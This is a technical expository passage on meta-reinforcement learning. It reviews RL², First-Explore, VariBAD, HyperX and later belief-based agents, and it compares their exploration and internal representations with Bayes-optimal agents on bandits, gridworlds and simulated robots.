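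To find the cause, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins policy's choices. It then performed as well as the Gittins policy on new bandits, so the network can represent a much better policy than the one that reward training found. They conclude that the bottleneck is the outer algorithm, which searches for good weights, and not the size of the memory.

The discount may also have contributed, though Duan and colleagues did not test this. They trained with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. At the first pull, a reward 100 pulls later therefore counts for 37% of its value and a reward on the last of 500 pulls for less than 1%, while the test score counts every reward in full. Discounting later rewards this heavily in training could lead to too little exploration in such a long run.

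### Random decision problems and mazes

The second set of experiments used randomly generated MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions. Each episode lasted 10 steps, and the network had between 10 and 100 episodes to learn the rewards and transitions. Duan and colleagues compared the network with a version of Thompson sampling for MDPs, an optimistic variant of it, and several methods with exploration bonuses.

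With 10 episodes, RL² scored 156.2, against 150.2 for the best of the other methods and 134.8 for the greedy one. It kept a narrow lead at 50 episodes and lost it at 75. At 100 episodes it scored 1,913.7, while the optimistic variant of Thompson sampling scored 1,973.9. Duan and colleagues again attribute the later deficit to the difficulty of the outer learning problem, which grows with trial length. They attribute the early lead to exploiting sooner. Ten episodes contain only 100 steps for 50 combinations of state and action, which is too few to learn how the task works in detail. RL² may also have led early partly because it can react to every reward, whereas the Thompson samplers and the greedy method revise their plans only between episodes.

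The last experiment placed the network in a maze with only images as input. It received a reward of 1 for reaching a target, and lost 0.04 per step and 0.001 for hitting a wall. Training used 1,000 small mazes with two episodes in each, and testing used 1,000 others. On the small mazes, successful routes averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, so the network was using what it had found. On mazes larger than those in training, the average fell from 180.1 to 151.8. In episodes three to five, which were not part of training, routes became somewhat longer again in mazes of both sizes.

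The maze results come from the best training run, and Duan and colleagues report that performance varied greatly with the random starting weights. Even the best network sometimes failed to retain the target's location and searched for it again in the second episode. The task also makes exploration fairly easy to learn, because a search that finds the target is rewarded in the same episode.

### Paying for information

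Wang and colleagues trained a smaller network, with 48 recurrent units, using a different outer algorithm. They first tested it on a bandit with two independent arms and 100 pulls. After 20,000 training runs, the network had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling but higher than the Gittins index. That result is an average over the best 5 of 100 combinations of training settings, which they picked on one set of test bandits and scored on another.

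Wang and colleagues then made the two success rates add up to 1, so that each pull gave information about both arms. Networks trained on these bandits did about as well on them as the Gittins index and better than networks trained on independent arms. They did worse on independent arms, as expected of learners with a different prior. These results show that the networks adapted to the training distribution, but they aren't evidence that the networks gave up immediate reward to explore. Always choosing the arm with the higher expected reward is optimal when the rates add up to 1, and Wang and colleagues note that the network could succeed this way.

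Their next experiment does test exploration that requires giving up immediate reward. Of 11 arms, one target arm gave a reward of 5 and nine others gave 1. The last arm gave between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount revealed which arm was the target. Each run lasted five pulls. On the first pull, the informative arm yields 0.55 on average and a random other arm yields 1.4, so a greedy learner would never start with the informative arm. Thompson sampling wouldn't either, because that arm is never the best one. But a learner that pulls it once and then goes to the target averages a total of 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55, compared with 11 for a learner that tries the other arms until it finds the target.

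The trained network followed the optimal strategy of pulling the informative arm first and the target arm on every later pull. Neither greedy choice nor Thompson sampling would produce this behaviour, so it is better evidence that the learned policy accounts for the value of information than a high score on an ordinary bandit.

However, the training conditions favoured learning to explore. Suppose that early in training the network uses the revealed information correctly with probability q on each later pull and otherwise picks one of the ten other arms at random. Pulling the informative arm first yields 0.85 less than a random choice among the other ten, and each correct use of the information yields 3.6 more than a random choice. With the discount factor of 0.8 that Wang and colleagues used, exploring raises the return once q exceeds about 10%. In the two-pull problem with a safe arm at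 0.52, the threshold was 27%. Wang and colleagues also gave the network a bonus for keeping its choices random, which they reduced to zero during training.

In a harder task with images, the outcome depended heavily on luck. The network had to choose repeatedly between two unfamiliar pictures, one of which always gave a reward and the other a penalty, so a single choice was enough to find out which was which. With the best settings and a two-layer memory, 43% of training runs reached the highest possible performance, compared with 26% for a single-layer memory.

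### The trap of costly early exploration

Norman and Clune designed several tasks to study the trap described earlier, in which a network that cannot yet use what it finds by exploring learns not to explore.

Norman and Clune's bandit had ten arms and lasted 100 pulls. The first arm always gave a reward of 0.5, and the average rewards of the other nine came from a normal distribution centred on 0. Four of five RL² networks learned to pull the first arm every time, for a total reward of 50. Norman and Clune then lowered the first arm's reward to 0, so that trying another arm no longer meant giving up reward on average. The average total for RL² rose from 56.1 to 117.9, even though the new version offered strictly less reward. They had tuned RL² separately for each version, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the lower score in the first.

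This also helps explain why Duan and colleagues didn't see the problem. In their bandits, all arms look the same at the start, and the first pull of any arm has the same expected reward.

The remedy, First-Explore, trains two policies that share most of one transformer network. The exploiting policy learns to maximize reward in a single episode, using what earlier exploration revealed. The exploring policy learns to produce episodes that help the exploiting policy do better than before. It isn't penalized for reward lost during exploration, which removes the pressure that creates the trap. After training, Norman and Clune test different numbers of exploring episodes on new tasks and keep the number that yields the highest total reward, including the reward lost while exploring.

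They tested the method on two more tasks. Dark Treasure Rooms is a grid with eight hidden objects, each worth between −4 and 2, and the learner has ten episodes in the same room. An unknown object is worth −1 on average. One in three is positive, with an average value of 1, so trying an unknown object is worthwhile only if the learner can return to a good one more than three times. In Ray Maze, the learner uses distance readings to navigate to one of three locations per episode. Each location gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and −1 otherwise. The table also includes VariBAD, which the next section explains, and HyperX, whose novelty bonus fades during training.

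| Task | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Treasure Rooms, objects worth −4 to 2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Dark Treasure Rooms, objects worth 0 to 2 | 11.1 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Ray Maze | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

In the version of the treasure rooms where objects could be harmful, RL² and VariBAD rarely moved, and in Ray Maze they learned to spin on the spot. When the objects were never harmful, all the methods explored, though First-Explore still did best.

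Ray Maze is simple enough to compare First-Explore with the optimal policy. Norman and Clune calculate that the best policy visits one location in the first of four episodes and returns to it if it was good. If it was bad, the policy tries a second location, and after a second failure it stops. This earns at most 0.64 on average. A policy that explores for exactly one episode can earn at most −0.4 + 3 × 0.3 = 0.5, because it has no second try after a failure. First-Explore earns 0.47, which is close to this limit. Most of its shortfall from the optimum may therefore come from its fixed schedule, whereas a Bayes-optimal learner decides after each result whether to keep exploring.

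Norman and Clune acknowledge this limit and two others. The exploring policy learns to help only the next exploiting episode, so it plans sequences of explorations poorly. It also has no incentive to avoid harm. Their example is a kitchen robot that makes dangerous mistakes while trying a new recipe, because penalties during exploration have little effect on what it learns.

Researchers who train language models also have to choose which rewards to count. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) trains a model that searches for answers over repeated attempts. Rewards from all attempts count by default, but the method has an option to ignore those from designated exploration attempts during training. Norman and Clune had criticized an earlier version of this idea, E-RL², because the training algorithm must still determine which exploratory episode led to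 a later success, and because the designer has to fix the number of exploratory episodes in advance.

### Long runs and unfamiliar tasks

RL² must condense a growing history into its memory, and Duan and colleagues had suggested that very long runs would need a better architecture. *RL³* (Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2023) adds a conventional reinforcement learner that starts afresh on each task. This learner estimates the long-run value of every action from the data so far and passes the estimates to the network, along with counts of how often the network has tried each action. The number of estimates does not grow with the history, and with enough data they show the best action even in a task unlike those in training.

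Bhatia and colleagues compared RL³ with a version of RL² they had updated with a transformer and a newer outer algorithm. Five-arm bandits left little room for improvement, and the two scored 393.2 and 392.1 over 500 pulls. On random MDPs they were about equal for up to 500 steps. In longer runs RL³ kept improving, while RL² got worse relative to a learner that knew the task. RL³ also did better in gridworlds, including versions with more obstacles or hazards than in training. On the larger grids it matched RL² after 30% of the training iterations, although each task took about twice as much computation. RL³ still trains a single policy on total reward, so nothing in its design removes the trap Norman and Clune found.

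*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, reports the same weaknesses. It describes RL² as Bayes-optimal on simple bandits but very poor in the long run on simulated locomotion and on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. Its performance there improves slightly at first and then hardly at all. However, the survey draws on older experiments and notes that RL² does better with newer outer algorithms than with TRPO. Bhatia and colleagues also cite evidence that a carefully implemented recurrent learner can compete with more specialized methods, so some of the bad results may be due to old implementations.

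Better training signals for the memory sometimes help. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) compares RL² with a network that also has predictive modules. Both came close to the Bayes-optimal return on the easier tasks. Only the network with predictive modules came close on the hardest version of the Tiger problem, where the learner must listen for a tiger before choosing a door and often mishears. RL² also failed to learn the optimal policy on the oracle bandit task, which the other network solved.

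*METTA* (2026) instead replaces the recurrent memory with one that adapts more actively during a task. In long tasks with rare rewards, its success rate rose quickly while those of the other methods stayed much lower. On Meta-World task families absent from training, it led in success rate by up to about 40% and generalized substantially better than RL². *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* keeps the original training method but replaces the recurrent network with a pretrained language model.

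## VariBAD, a network that infers which task it faces

In RL², reward alone trains both what the network remembers about a task and how it acts on that memory. VariBAD, short for variational Bayes-Adaptive Deep RL, trains one part to infer the task by predicting rewards and state changes, and another part to act on that inference by learning from reward. Luisa Zintgraf and colleagues introduced the method in *VariBAD* and added more experiments in a 2021 journal version. The goal is still the Bayes-optimal policy for the training distribution, but the policy receives an approximate belief about the task as an explicit input.

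### How the parts fit together

The tasks in a training distribution often differ in only a few ways, such as the location of a goal. VariBAD summarizes these differences in a short list of numbers, z. It has to learn an encoding in which z, the current state and the chosen action are enough to predict what happens next. The designer doesn't specify what the numbers mean.

The encoder is a recurrent network that reads the latest state, action and reward at each step. It outputs a mean and a variance for each number in z. Together, these define a normal distribution q(z | hₜ), which is the approximate belief given the history hₜ up to step t. The decoder takes a value of z sampled from this distribution and predicts the task's rewards and state transitions. The policy chooses an action based on the current state and all the means and variances.

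*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* describes VariBAD as a combination of RL² and PEARL. PEARL also infers a distribution over task codes, but acts on a single code drawn from it, much like Thompson sampling. VariBAD's policy takes the whole distribution as input, so it can behave differently while the task is still uncertain.

Without the decoder and its training signal, VariBAD would be essentially RL². Zintgraf and colleagues normally use reward to train only the policy, and prediction errors to train the encoder and decoder. They roughly estimate that VariBAD took 48 hours to train on one simulated robot, compared with 60 for RL². They also found RL² less stable, which they suspect is because it passes the reward signal back through the recurrent network. When they also used reward to train VariBAD's encoder, results improved slightly on one task and got much worse on another.

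The decoder has no role after training. On a new task the weights stay fixed, and the encoder updates the belief after every step.

### The training objective

The encoder and decoder should together make the record of a whole run as probable as possible. Computing that probability exactly would mean averaging over every possible z, so VariBAD instead maximizes a lower bound on its logarithm, the evidence lower bound (ELBO). For step t in a run of length T, it is

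ELBOₜ = E[log p(h_T | z)] − KL(q(z | hₜ) ‖ q(z | hₜ₋₁))

where E averages over values of z drawn from q(z | hₜ). The full objective is the average over training tasks of

J + λ Σₜ ELBOₜ

Here J is the expected total reward, and λ sets how much prediction counts relative to reward.

The first term of the ELBO is the log-probability that the decoder assigns to the run's states and rewards, given the actions. It is a sum with one term for each transition and one for each reward. In the simulated-robot experiments, Zintgraf and colleagues had the decoder predict only rewards, which worked better even on a task where the robot's physical properties varied.

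The second term is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It penalizes the encoder for changing its belief between steps, so a change is worthwhile only if it improves the predictions enough. The first belief has no predecessor, so it is compared with a standard normal distribution. Comparing each later belief with the previous one imitates Bayes' rule, in which each belief is the prior for the next observation. When Zintgraf and colleagues compared every belief with the same standard normal distribution instead, performance dropped significantly on a navigation task with sparse rewards, and in a gridworld the encoder became less certain after the agent found the goal.

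The encoder receives only the history up to step t, but the decoder must predict the whole run, including later steps. This is possible because training uses complete records. Suppose an agent has searched part of a grid without finding the goal. If the decoder had to predict only the past, it could predict "no reward" everywhere and always be right, so training would not push z to record where the goal might still be. Predicting the future requires z to separate cells the agent has ruled out from cells that may hold the goal.

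Zintgraf and colleagues tested this. Decoders trained to predict only the past predicted almost no reward anywhere until the agent reached the goal, and the agents performed worse. Predicting only the next step also hurt performance. Predicting only the future worked well, but the decoder made spurious predictions for cells the agent had already searched, because the agent seldom returned to them and mistakes there had little effect.

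The objective doesn't necessarily make q a true probability distribution over tasks. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be in cell A or cell B, and the rest of the run visits both. The encoder could give probability 1/2 to a code for "certainly A" and 1/2 to a code for "certainly B". Half of the codes drawn would then assign probability zero to what happens, making the average log-probability minus infinity. A single code for "A or B, equally likely" scores 2 × log(1/2), or −1.39. Training therefore favours individual codes that express uncertainty, which the encoder can represent through its means as well as its variances. This fits the result of one experiment, where removing the KL term made the variances collapse to zero but reduced performance only slightly. The approximate belief is perhaps best understood as a summary of the history that supports good predictions, and its variance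 alone may not show how uncertain the agent is.

### Searching for a hidden goal

Zintgraf and colleagues first tested VariBAD on a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden goal. The agent starts in a corner, and the goal can be anywhere except the start and the three cells around it, which leaves 21 possibilities. Each step on the goal gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives −0.1. An episode lasts 15 steps, after which the agent returns to the start while the goal stays in place. Training maximized the total reward over four episodes.

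An agent that knows where the goal is walks straight there and stays. Its total reward averages 11.1 per episode, counting the reward for the step that reaches the goal.

The Bayes-optimal agent has to search for the goal. Its first step can only reach a cell that can't contain the goal, but it can check a new candidate on each of the other 14 steps. It therefore finds the goal in the first episode in two-thirds of tasks, for an average return of 4.0. Its best strategy is to leave seven candidates unchecked along one direct path from the start to the opposite corner. If it hasn't found the goal by the second episode, it walks that path and reaches each remaining candidate as early as an informed agent could, so it matches the informed agent from the second episode on.

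Thompson sampling, called posterior sampling in tasks like this one, draws a possible goal from the belief and takes the shortest route to it. If the cell is empty, the agent draws another. It did not match the informed agent until the sixth episode. Because it acts as though the drawn goal were the real one, it treats a shortest route through cells it has already searched as no worse than one through new cells, so it retraces its steps. It also has no reason to leave the remaining candidates where they will be easy to search in the next episode.

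Drawing only one goal per episode, as PEARL does, is even less efficient. An agent that takes the shortest route to a randomly drawn goal checks fewer than four candidates on average, so it has at most a 17% chance of finding the real goal in the first episode, compared with 67% for the Bayes-optimal agent.

VariBAD learned to search systematically and, averaged over 20 training runs, matched the informed agent from the third episode on. It always took its preferred action in these tests, so the search didn't come from random choices. The decoder predicted no reward in searched cells and slightly overestimated the probability of reward in the others. Once the agent found the goal, its belief settled on that cell.

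VariBAD learned the exact Bayes-optimal policy in 4 of the 20 runs, while RL² never did. Both came very close in the remaining runs, but the candidate cells they left for the second episode did not all lie on one direct path. If one leftover cell takes two extra steps to reach, the agent loses 2.2 in return in one task out of 21, or about 0.1 on average. Average return can therefore hardly distinguish an exact solution from a near miss, and the difference was found only by inspecting individual runs. A clearer gap appeared when Zintgraf and colleagues let the agents continue for six episodes, two more than in training. The performance of RL² dropped after the fourth episode, while VariBAD's belief and behaviour remained stable.

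### Simulated robots

The next experiments used MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In three of the six tasks, a robot had to find out whether to run forwards or backwards. In the others, it had to match an unknown speed, reach an unknown location, or walk with unknown physical properties. VariBAD did better than RL² on five tasks and equally well on the speed task. On several tasks, it did nearly as well as an agent that received a description of the task.

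VariBAD also did much better in the first episode than PEARL, E-MAML and ProMP. These comparisons are weaker evidence of good exploration, because none of the three methods can adapt within a first episode. E-MAML and ProMP adapt by updating their weights after collecting whole episodes. PEARL draws one possible task and acts as if it were the true one for the entire episode, so its robot could run the wrong way throughout. PEARL performed well from the third episode and needed less training data than VariBAD.

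Exploration is also easy in these tasks, because every step gives an informative reward and a few steps are enough to identify the task. Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues note in their later work on HyperX that better exploration cannot improve results on many standard benchmarks.

The robot-arm tasks in Meta-World are harder. In the first episode, VariBAD succeeded in 100% of tests both at reaching an unknown position and at pushing an object to one. RL² had scored 45% and 87% respectively after ten episodes. The RL² figures come from the paper that introduced the benchmark, so differences in implementation may explain part of the gap. When the arm had to pick up an object and place it somewhere, VariBAD's success rate averaged only 29% across 20 training runs. Six runs solved the task almost perfectly, and the other 14 learned nothing.

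### Outside the training distribution

Zintgraf and colleagues expect VariBAD to fail in two ways on tasks unlike those in training. The encoder may update its belief wrongly, and the policy may choose poor actions when given a belief it was not trained on.

Some failures of this kind would affect an exact Bayesian learner too. If someone moved the gridworld's goal next to the start, a Bayes-optimal agent with the training distribution as its prior would have no reason to look there. VariBAD has the additional problem that its response is unpredictable if it reaches the goal by chance, because training never covered that observation.

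*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with another kind of agent, MetaBFM. It became nearly perfect on six Meta-World tasks that each varied a single skill, for example by changing hidden parameters. It also matched a conventional meta-RL agent on 45 different training tasks, but it failed to generalize to five held-out manipulation tasks. This suggests that even 45 tasks can be too few for an agent to learn how to approach a new one.

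### HyperX and the problem of finding good exploration

The 14 failed runs on the pick-and-place task have a different cause. The test tasks resembled the training tasks, but during training the agents apparently never found behaviour that earned enough reward to learn from. Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues studied this problem in *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced HyperX.

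One of their tasks, Treasure Mountain, shows how training can settle on the wrong way to explore. A treasure is hidden on a circle, and the agent has 100 steps. It can walk around the circle until it finds the treasure, or climb a mountain in the middle and see the treasure's coordinates from there. The agent gets a reward of 10 for each step at the treasure, a penalty of 5 on ordinary ground, and a penalty of up to 5.5 on the mountain. By a rough calculation, climbing saves about ten steps of searching on average, each worth 15 in reward, and adds only about 2 in total penalties. Yet VariBAD and RL² learned to walk around the circle in all ten training runs. This is the trap that Norman and Clune describe, because the agent learns to avoid the mountain before it can use the view.

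HyperX adds two bonuses to VariBAD's reward during training:

J + λ₁ × (novelty of the state and belief) + λ₂ × (decoder's prediction error)

To measure novelty, HyperX trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. The copy is accurate for combinations of state and belief that have come up often, so a large error marks a new one. The belief is included because the same place can be worth revisiting once the agent has learned something. The second bonus sends the agent to places where the decoder predicts badly, which provides data for improving the decoder. Without this bonus, the novelty bonus is of little use early in training, because the beliefs aren't yet meaningful. The weights on both bonuses shrink to zero over training.

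On Treasure Mountain, HyperX learned to climb in all ten runs. It did so in about 70% of runs with the prediction-error bonus alone, and in none with the novelty bonus alone.

The most informative experiment used a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, whose task is to run either forwards or backwards. The robot gets no reward for running until it is more than 5 units from the start, and it has 200 steps. The best plan is to run far enough in one direction to find out whether it is correct, and turn around if it isn't. The exact belief is easy to calculate because it is 50–50 until the first reward from beyond 5 units, and certain afterwards. Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues could therefore give an agent the exact belief and check whether bad inference was the problem. They also included a method by Jan Humplik and colleagues that learns its belief from true task descriptions during training.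 The table shows average returns.

| Agent | No bonus | Novelty of state | Novelty of state and belief | Novelty of state and belief, plus prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact belief | −3.0 | 639 | 824 | not applicable |
| VariBAD | −1.1 | not reported | 462 | 819.6 (HyperX) |
| RL² | −0.7 | 463 | 477 | not applicable |
| Humplik and colleagues | −0.1 | not reported | 840 | 850 |

Even with the exact belief, the agent learned nothing useful without a bonus, so the failure must come from how training searches for a policy rather than from wrong inference. A bonus based only on new states helped partly. The agent learned to leave the central zone, but after going the wrong way it returned to the middle and stayed there, because it had already seen the states on the other side too often for them to earn a bonus. A bonus for new combinations of state and belief gave it a reason to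 continue, since those same states were unfamiliar when paired with its new belief.

A gridworld with three goals, worth 1, 10 and 100 per step, gave a similar result. Each goal became available only after the agent reached the one before, and the third was back in the room where the agent started. VariBAD stayed at the first goal. VariBAD with a bonus for new states found the second, and only HyperX found the third.

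HyperX did not solve every problem. On the pick-and-place task its success rate was 43%, compared with VariBAD's 29%. Nine of its 20 training runs succeeded, compared with six of VariBAD's, a difference that could easily be chance. When the arm received a reward only for complete success, each method learned something in just one run out of 20. HyperX also did badly in Norman and Clune's experiments, described earlier, in treasure rooms where most objects are harmful. A bonus makes the network more likely to try exploration that lowers immediate reward during training, but the network must still learn to use what it finds to earn more reward before the bonus fades.

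### Belief-based agents since 2025

Later work keeps VariBAD's separation of inference and action but changes one part or the other. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* uses a very similar encoder and decoder, and its agent solved the difficult Tiger problem, where RL² failed. VariBAD assumes that the task stays fixed until the next reset, but the newer study also tests tasks that change during a run, so old information can become obsolete. These include bandits whose success rates change and a version of the Tiger problem in which the tiger moves. The paper also reports that better belief representations led to better generalization.

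*Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changes the encoder. Its method, SimBelief, learns one belief about the specific task and another about what that task shares with similar ones. The shared belief can omit details that the agent needs while exploring, so training penalizes it for differing too much from the specific belief. The policy explores using the two beliefs combined.

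de Vries, He and colleagues (2026), in *VariBASed*, add planning. VariBAD's policy reacts to the belief without simulating what might happen next, although its designers had suggested using the decoder for that purpose. The newer method simulates many possible futures from the current state and belief, and favours first actions that lead to more predicted reward. The policy then learns to imitate the planner's choices, which gives the planner a better starting point in the next round. De Vries and colleagues tested it on a function-optimization problem and a gridworld with uncertain rewards. More planning improved both the amount of experience needed for training and the running time, and they report an advantage over methods without planning such as RL².

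They also prove that repeating these two steps would converge to the Bayes-optimal policy if planning and imitation were exact and the initial policy gave enough probability to every action. The working system only approximates exact planning and imitation. HyperX addresses the practical side of the requirement on the initial policy, since a planner can't favour the mountain path if its simulated futures never include a climb or its model hasn't learned what the view from the top means.

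## What trained networks compute, compared with exact Bayes-optimal agents

VariBAD is designed to track a belief, while RL² has only a memory shaped by reward. Both can earn close to the Bayes-optimal reward, so we can't tell from reward alone whether a network like RL² tracks a belief. Ortega and colleagues' theory predicts that a fully trained network acts Bayes-optimally and that its memory carries out the Bayesian updates. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested both predictions in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), using tasks small enough to solve exactly.

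### Why counts are enough

In a bandit where each pull succeeds or fails, a Bayes-optimal agent needs to remember only how many successes and failures each arm has given. Suppose an arm with success rate θ gives a success, a failure and another success. This sequence has probability θ × (1 − θ) × θ, as does any other ordering of two successes and one failure. Bayes' rule uses the outcomes only through this probability, so their order doesn't affect the agent's belief about θ. Under a uniform prior, the belief after s successes and f failures is proportional to θˢ(1 − θ)ᶠ. The two counts are therefore a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps all the information in the data about θ.

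With two arms, the agent needs four counts. After 20 pulls there are 4²⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible histories of choices and outcomes, but only 1,771 combinations of counts. The counts add up to the number of pulls so far, so an agent that knows the length of the run can calculate how many remain.

Mikulik and colleagues define what it means for a network to track these counts by describing both agents as state machines. A state machine has one rule that updates its state after each input and another that produces an output. The Bayesian agent's state is the four counts. A success on the left arm adds one to that arm's success count, and the output is the arm with the highest Gittins index. The network's state is a long list of unlabelled numbers. The network tracks the counts if one fixed mapping recovers them from its state after every history, and if its choices depend on its state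 in the same way that the Bayesian agent's choices depend on the counts.

### Behaviour and convergence

In ten tasks the network only had to predict the next observation, such as the toss of a coin with an unknown bias, the roll of a three-sided die, or a number from a Gaussian or exponential distribution. The other four tasks were two-armed bandits, two with 0-or-1 rewards and two with Gaussian rewards. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and its hidden parameters came from a fixed prior. The memory was an LSTM, a type of recurrent layer, with 32 units for prediction and 256 for bandits. Prediction networks trained for 10 million steps and bandit networks for 100 million. Bandit rewards were discounted by a factor of 0.95 per pull.

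Mikulik and colleagues compared behaviour in two ways. For predictions, they gave both agents the same observations and computed

average over episodes of Σₜ KL(Bayesian prediction at step t ‖ network's prediction at step t)

which is zero only if the predictions are identical. A direct comparison of choices wouldn't work for bandits, because several policies can be optimal. When both arms look the same at the start, for example, either is a correct first choice. They therefore compared rewards:

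| average over episodes of Σₜ (Bayesian agent's reward − network's reward) |

The researchers tested ten trained networks on each task over 500 episodes and described them as virtually indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal agents. In the plotted episodes, the networks matched those agents through step 30, ten steps beyond the length of the training episodes.

The prediction result is strong evidence because its measure compares the predictions themselves. The bandit result is weaker evidence because differences in reward can cancel out across episodes, and two policies can make different choices yet get nearly the same reward. For example, in Duan and colleagues' shortest runs, the greedy policy got about as much reward as the Gittins index. Mikulik and colleagues include no greedy baseline, so it's hard to tell how much of the match depends on exploration. The Gittins benchmark is also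 probably only approximately optimal for these 20-pull runs.

These bandits also make exploration relatively easy to learn. In three of them, both arms have the same prior. In the fourth, the expected success rates are 2/3 and 1/3, and the arm with the higher rate also has the higher Gittins index. An optimal agent therefore never has to give up expected immediate reward on its first pull, which reduces the risk of the trap that Norman and Clune describe.

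To study convergence, Mikulik and colleagues repeated these comparisons throughout training. The networks learned different parts of the episode at different times. The researchers also compared ten training runs with different random starting weights. They computed the distance between every pair of policies, and between each policy and the Bayes-optimal one, and plotted the distances as a two-dimensional map. The runs differed early on and then approached the Bayes-optimal policy in much the same way. The researchers conclude that this policy is a fixed point of training, meaning that training no longer changes a network that has reached it. For bandits, however, the distance was a difference in regret, so two networks at the same point on the map may still choose different arms.

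A further experiment used networks with limited memory, which had no recurrent layer and received only the last k steps as input. Short windows greatly reduced performance. With a window as long as the episode, performance recovered almost completely on some tasks, including the three-sided die, but levelled off on others. Such a window contains the entire history, so any remaining shortfall must come from the architecture or the training rather than from missing information.

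### Translating one agent's states into the other's

The third test looks inside the networks. Write g for the rule that updates an agent's state and f for the rule that produces its output, with N for the network and B for the Bayesian agent. The Bayesian agent simulates the network if there is a translation φ from the network's states to Bayesian states such that, for every state s and input x,

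φ(g_N(x, s)) = g_B(x, φ(s)) and f_N(x, s) = f_B(x, φ(s))

The left equation requires that updating and then translating leads to the same state as translating and then updating. The right equation requires both agents to produce the same output. Mikulik and colleagues count two agents as computationally equivalent if each can simulate the other.

Real networks satisfy these equations only approximately, so the translation has to be learned and its errors measured. The procedure has four steps:

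1. Give both agents the same history. In bandits, the trained network chooses the arms, and the Bayesian agent receives the same choices and rewards.
2. Reduce the network's memory, which contains 64 or 512 numbers, to the two to four directions in which it varies most. The number of directions equals the number of statistics the Bayesian agent needs.
3. Train a small neural network on 500 episodes to translate states, and measure its mean squared error on 500 new ones. This error is the state dissimilarity.
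4. Put the translated state into the other agent and compare its output with the original agent's. The difference is the output dissimilarity.

Translating the network's memory into the Bayesian agent's counts left both dissimilarities almost negligible, so the Bayesian agent simulates the network closely. The outputs did not always match in the opposite direction, from counts to memory.

Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more information than they need. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads put the Bayesian agent in the same state because both have the same counts, but they may leave the network in two different states. A function from the agent's counts to the network's memory can produce only one of those two states. Training doesn't push the network to merge them, because the reward is the same as long as both lead to the right output.

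The procedure may also cause part of the mismatch. The translation supplies only the main directions of the network's memory and sets the rest to their average values, so anything the network stored in the rest is lost. After training, the main directions accounted for 88% to 97% of the variation, depending on the task.

### The comparison with untrained networks

Untrained networks often had state dissimilarities about as low as trained ones. This is probably because a large network with random weights maps each history to its own point in memory, so a flexible translation can learn which counts belong to which point even though the network has learned nothing about the task. The reduction to a few directions doesn't distinguish trained networks from untrained ones either. Those directions accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation before training, and this share fell during training in 10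 of the 14 tasks.

Counts can often be recovered from the memory of random networks, so recovering them from a trained network is weak evidence that training produced a belief. The successful direction of the simulation test, which translates memory into counts, also adds little evidence beyond the match in behaviour. If the counts can be recovered and the trained network behaves like the Bayesian agent, the translation will have low errors in both states and outputs.

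Translating counts into memory is more demanding because it works only if the network treats histories with equal counts alike. The results in this direction were weaker. Because the paper defines equivalence as simulation in both directions, its conclusion that the two kinds of agent are "computationally equivalent" goes beyond its evidence. The results do support the narrower claim that the trained networks keep and use enough information to act almost optimally on these tasks.

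### The same test on harder tasks

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* applied the simulation test to more tasks, using histories generated by the Bayes-optimal agent. It examined the recurrent layer and a narrow bottleneck layer between the memory and the policy. The table gives average state dissimilarities, multiplied by 100, for a two-armed bandit with 40 pulls and for the oracle bandit, where one low-reward arm reveals which of ten others is best.

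| Network and layer | Two arms, network to Bayes | Two arms, Bayes to network | Oracle bandit, network to Bayes | Oracle bandit, Bayes to network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL², recurrent | 1.19 | 11.43 | 0.51 | 53.72 |
| RL², bottleneck | 5.41 | 5.38 | 6.45 | 51.29 |
| Predictive network, recurrent | 0.71 | 21.37 | 0.14 | 39.33 |
| Predictive network, bottleneck | 1.77 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 2.33 |

RL² and the predictive network both came close to the Bayes-optimal reward on the two-armed bandit, but only the predictive network had a compact belief, and only in its bottleneck. Its recurrent layer was even further from a minimal summary than that of RL². Whether a network represents the Bayesian belief can therefore depend on the layer. It also depends on the training signal, since the two networks differ only in the modules that predict observations and rewards and in how their encoders are trained.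 Training the predictive network's encoder on reward as well did not consistently improve the match to the Bayesian belief.

On the oracle bandit, RL² learned to give up immediate reward by pulling the informative arm first, but it didn't consistently use the information. The low error of 0.51 suggests that its recurrent layer usually contained the identity of the best arm, although this error varied a lot between training runs. If so, the policy failed to act on information the network had stored, and a test that only recovers beliefs from memory would miss this failure.

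The extra detail in RL²'s memory may also make it less adaptable. In the version of the Tiger problem where the tiger moves, both networks were trained with a clue that was right 70% of the time and were then given one that was right 80% of the time. The predictive network scored −15.9, which was close to optimal, while RL² scored −25.6. The predictive network's compact belief may explain its better score, but learning to predict could also have helped in other ways.

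### Beliefs inside transformers and language models

Transformers can look back at the whole history at every step, so they have less need than recurrent networks to compress it into counts. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang (2025) trained a transformer on navigation-like planning tasks and found that it stored intermediate results alongside its record of past events and retrieved them when choosing an action. This method differs from both standard approaches to reinforcement learning, which are planning with a model of the environment and learning action values directly.

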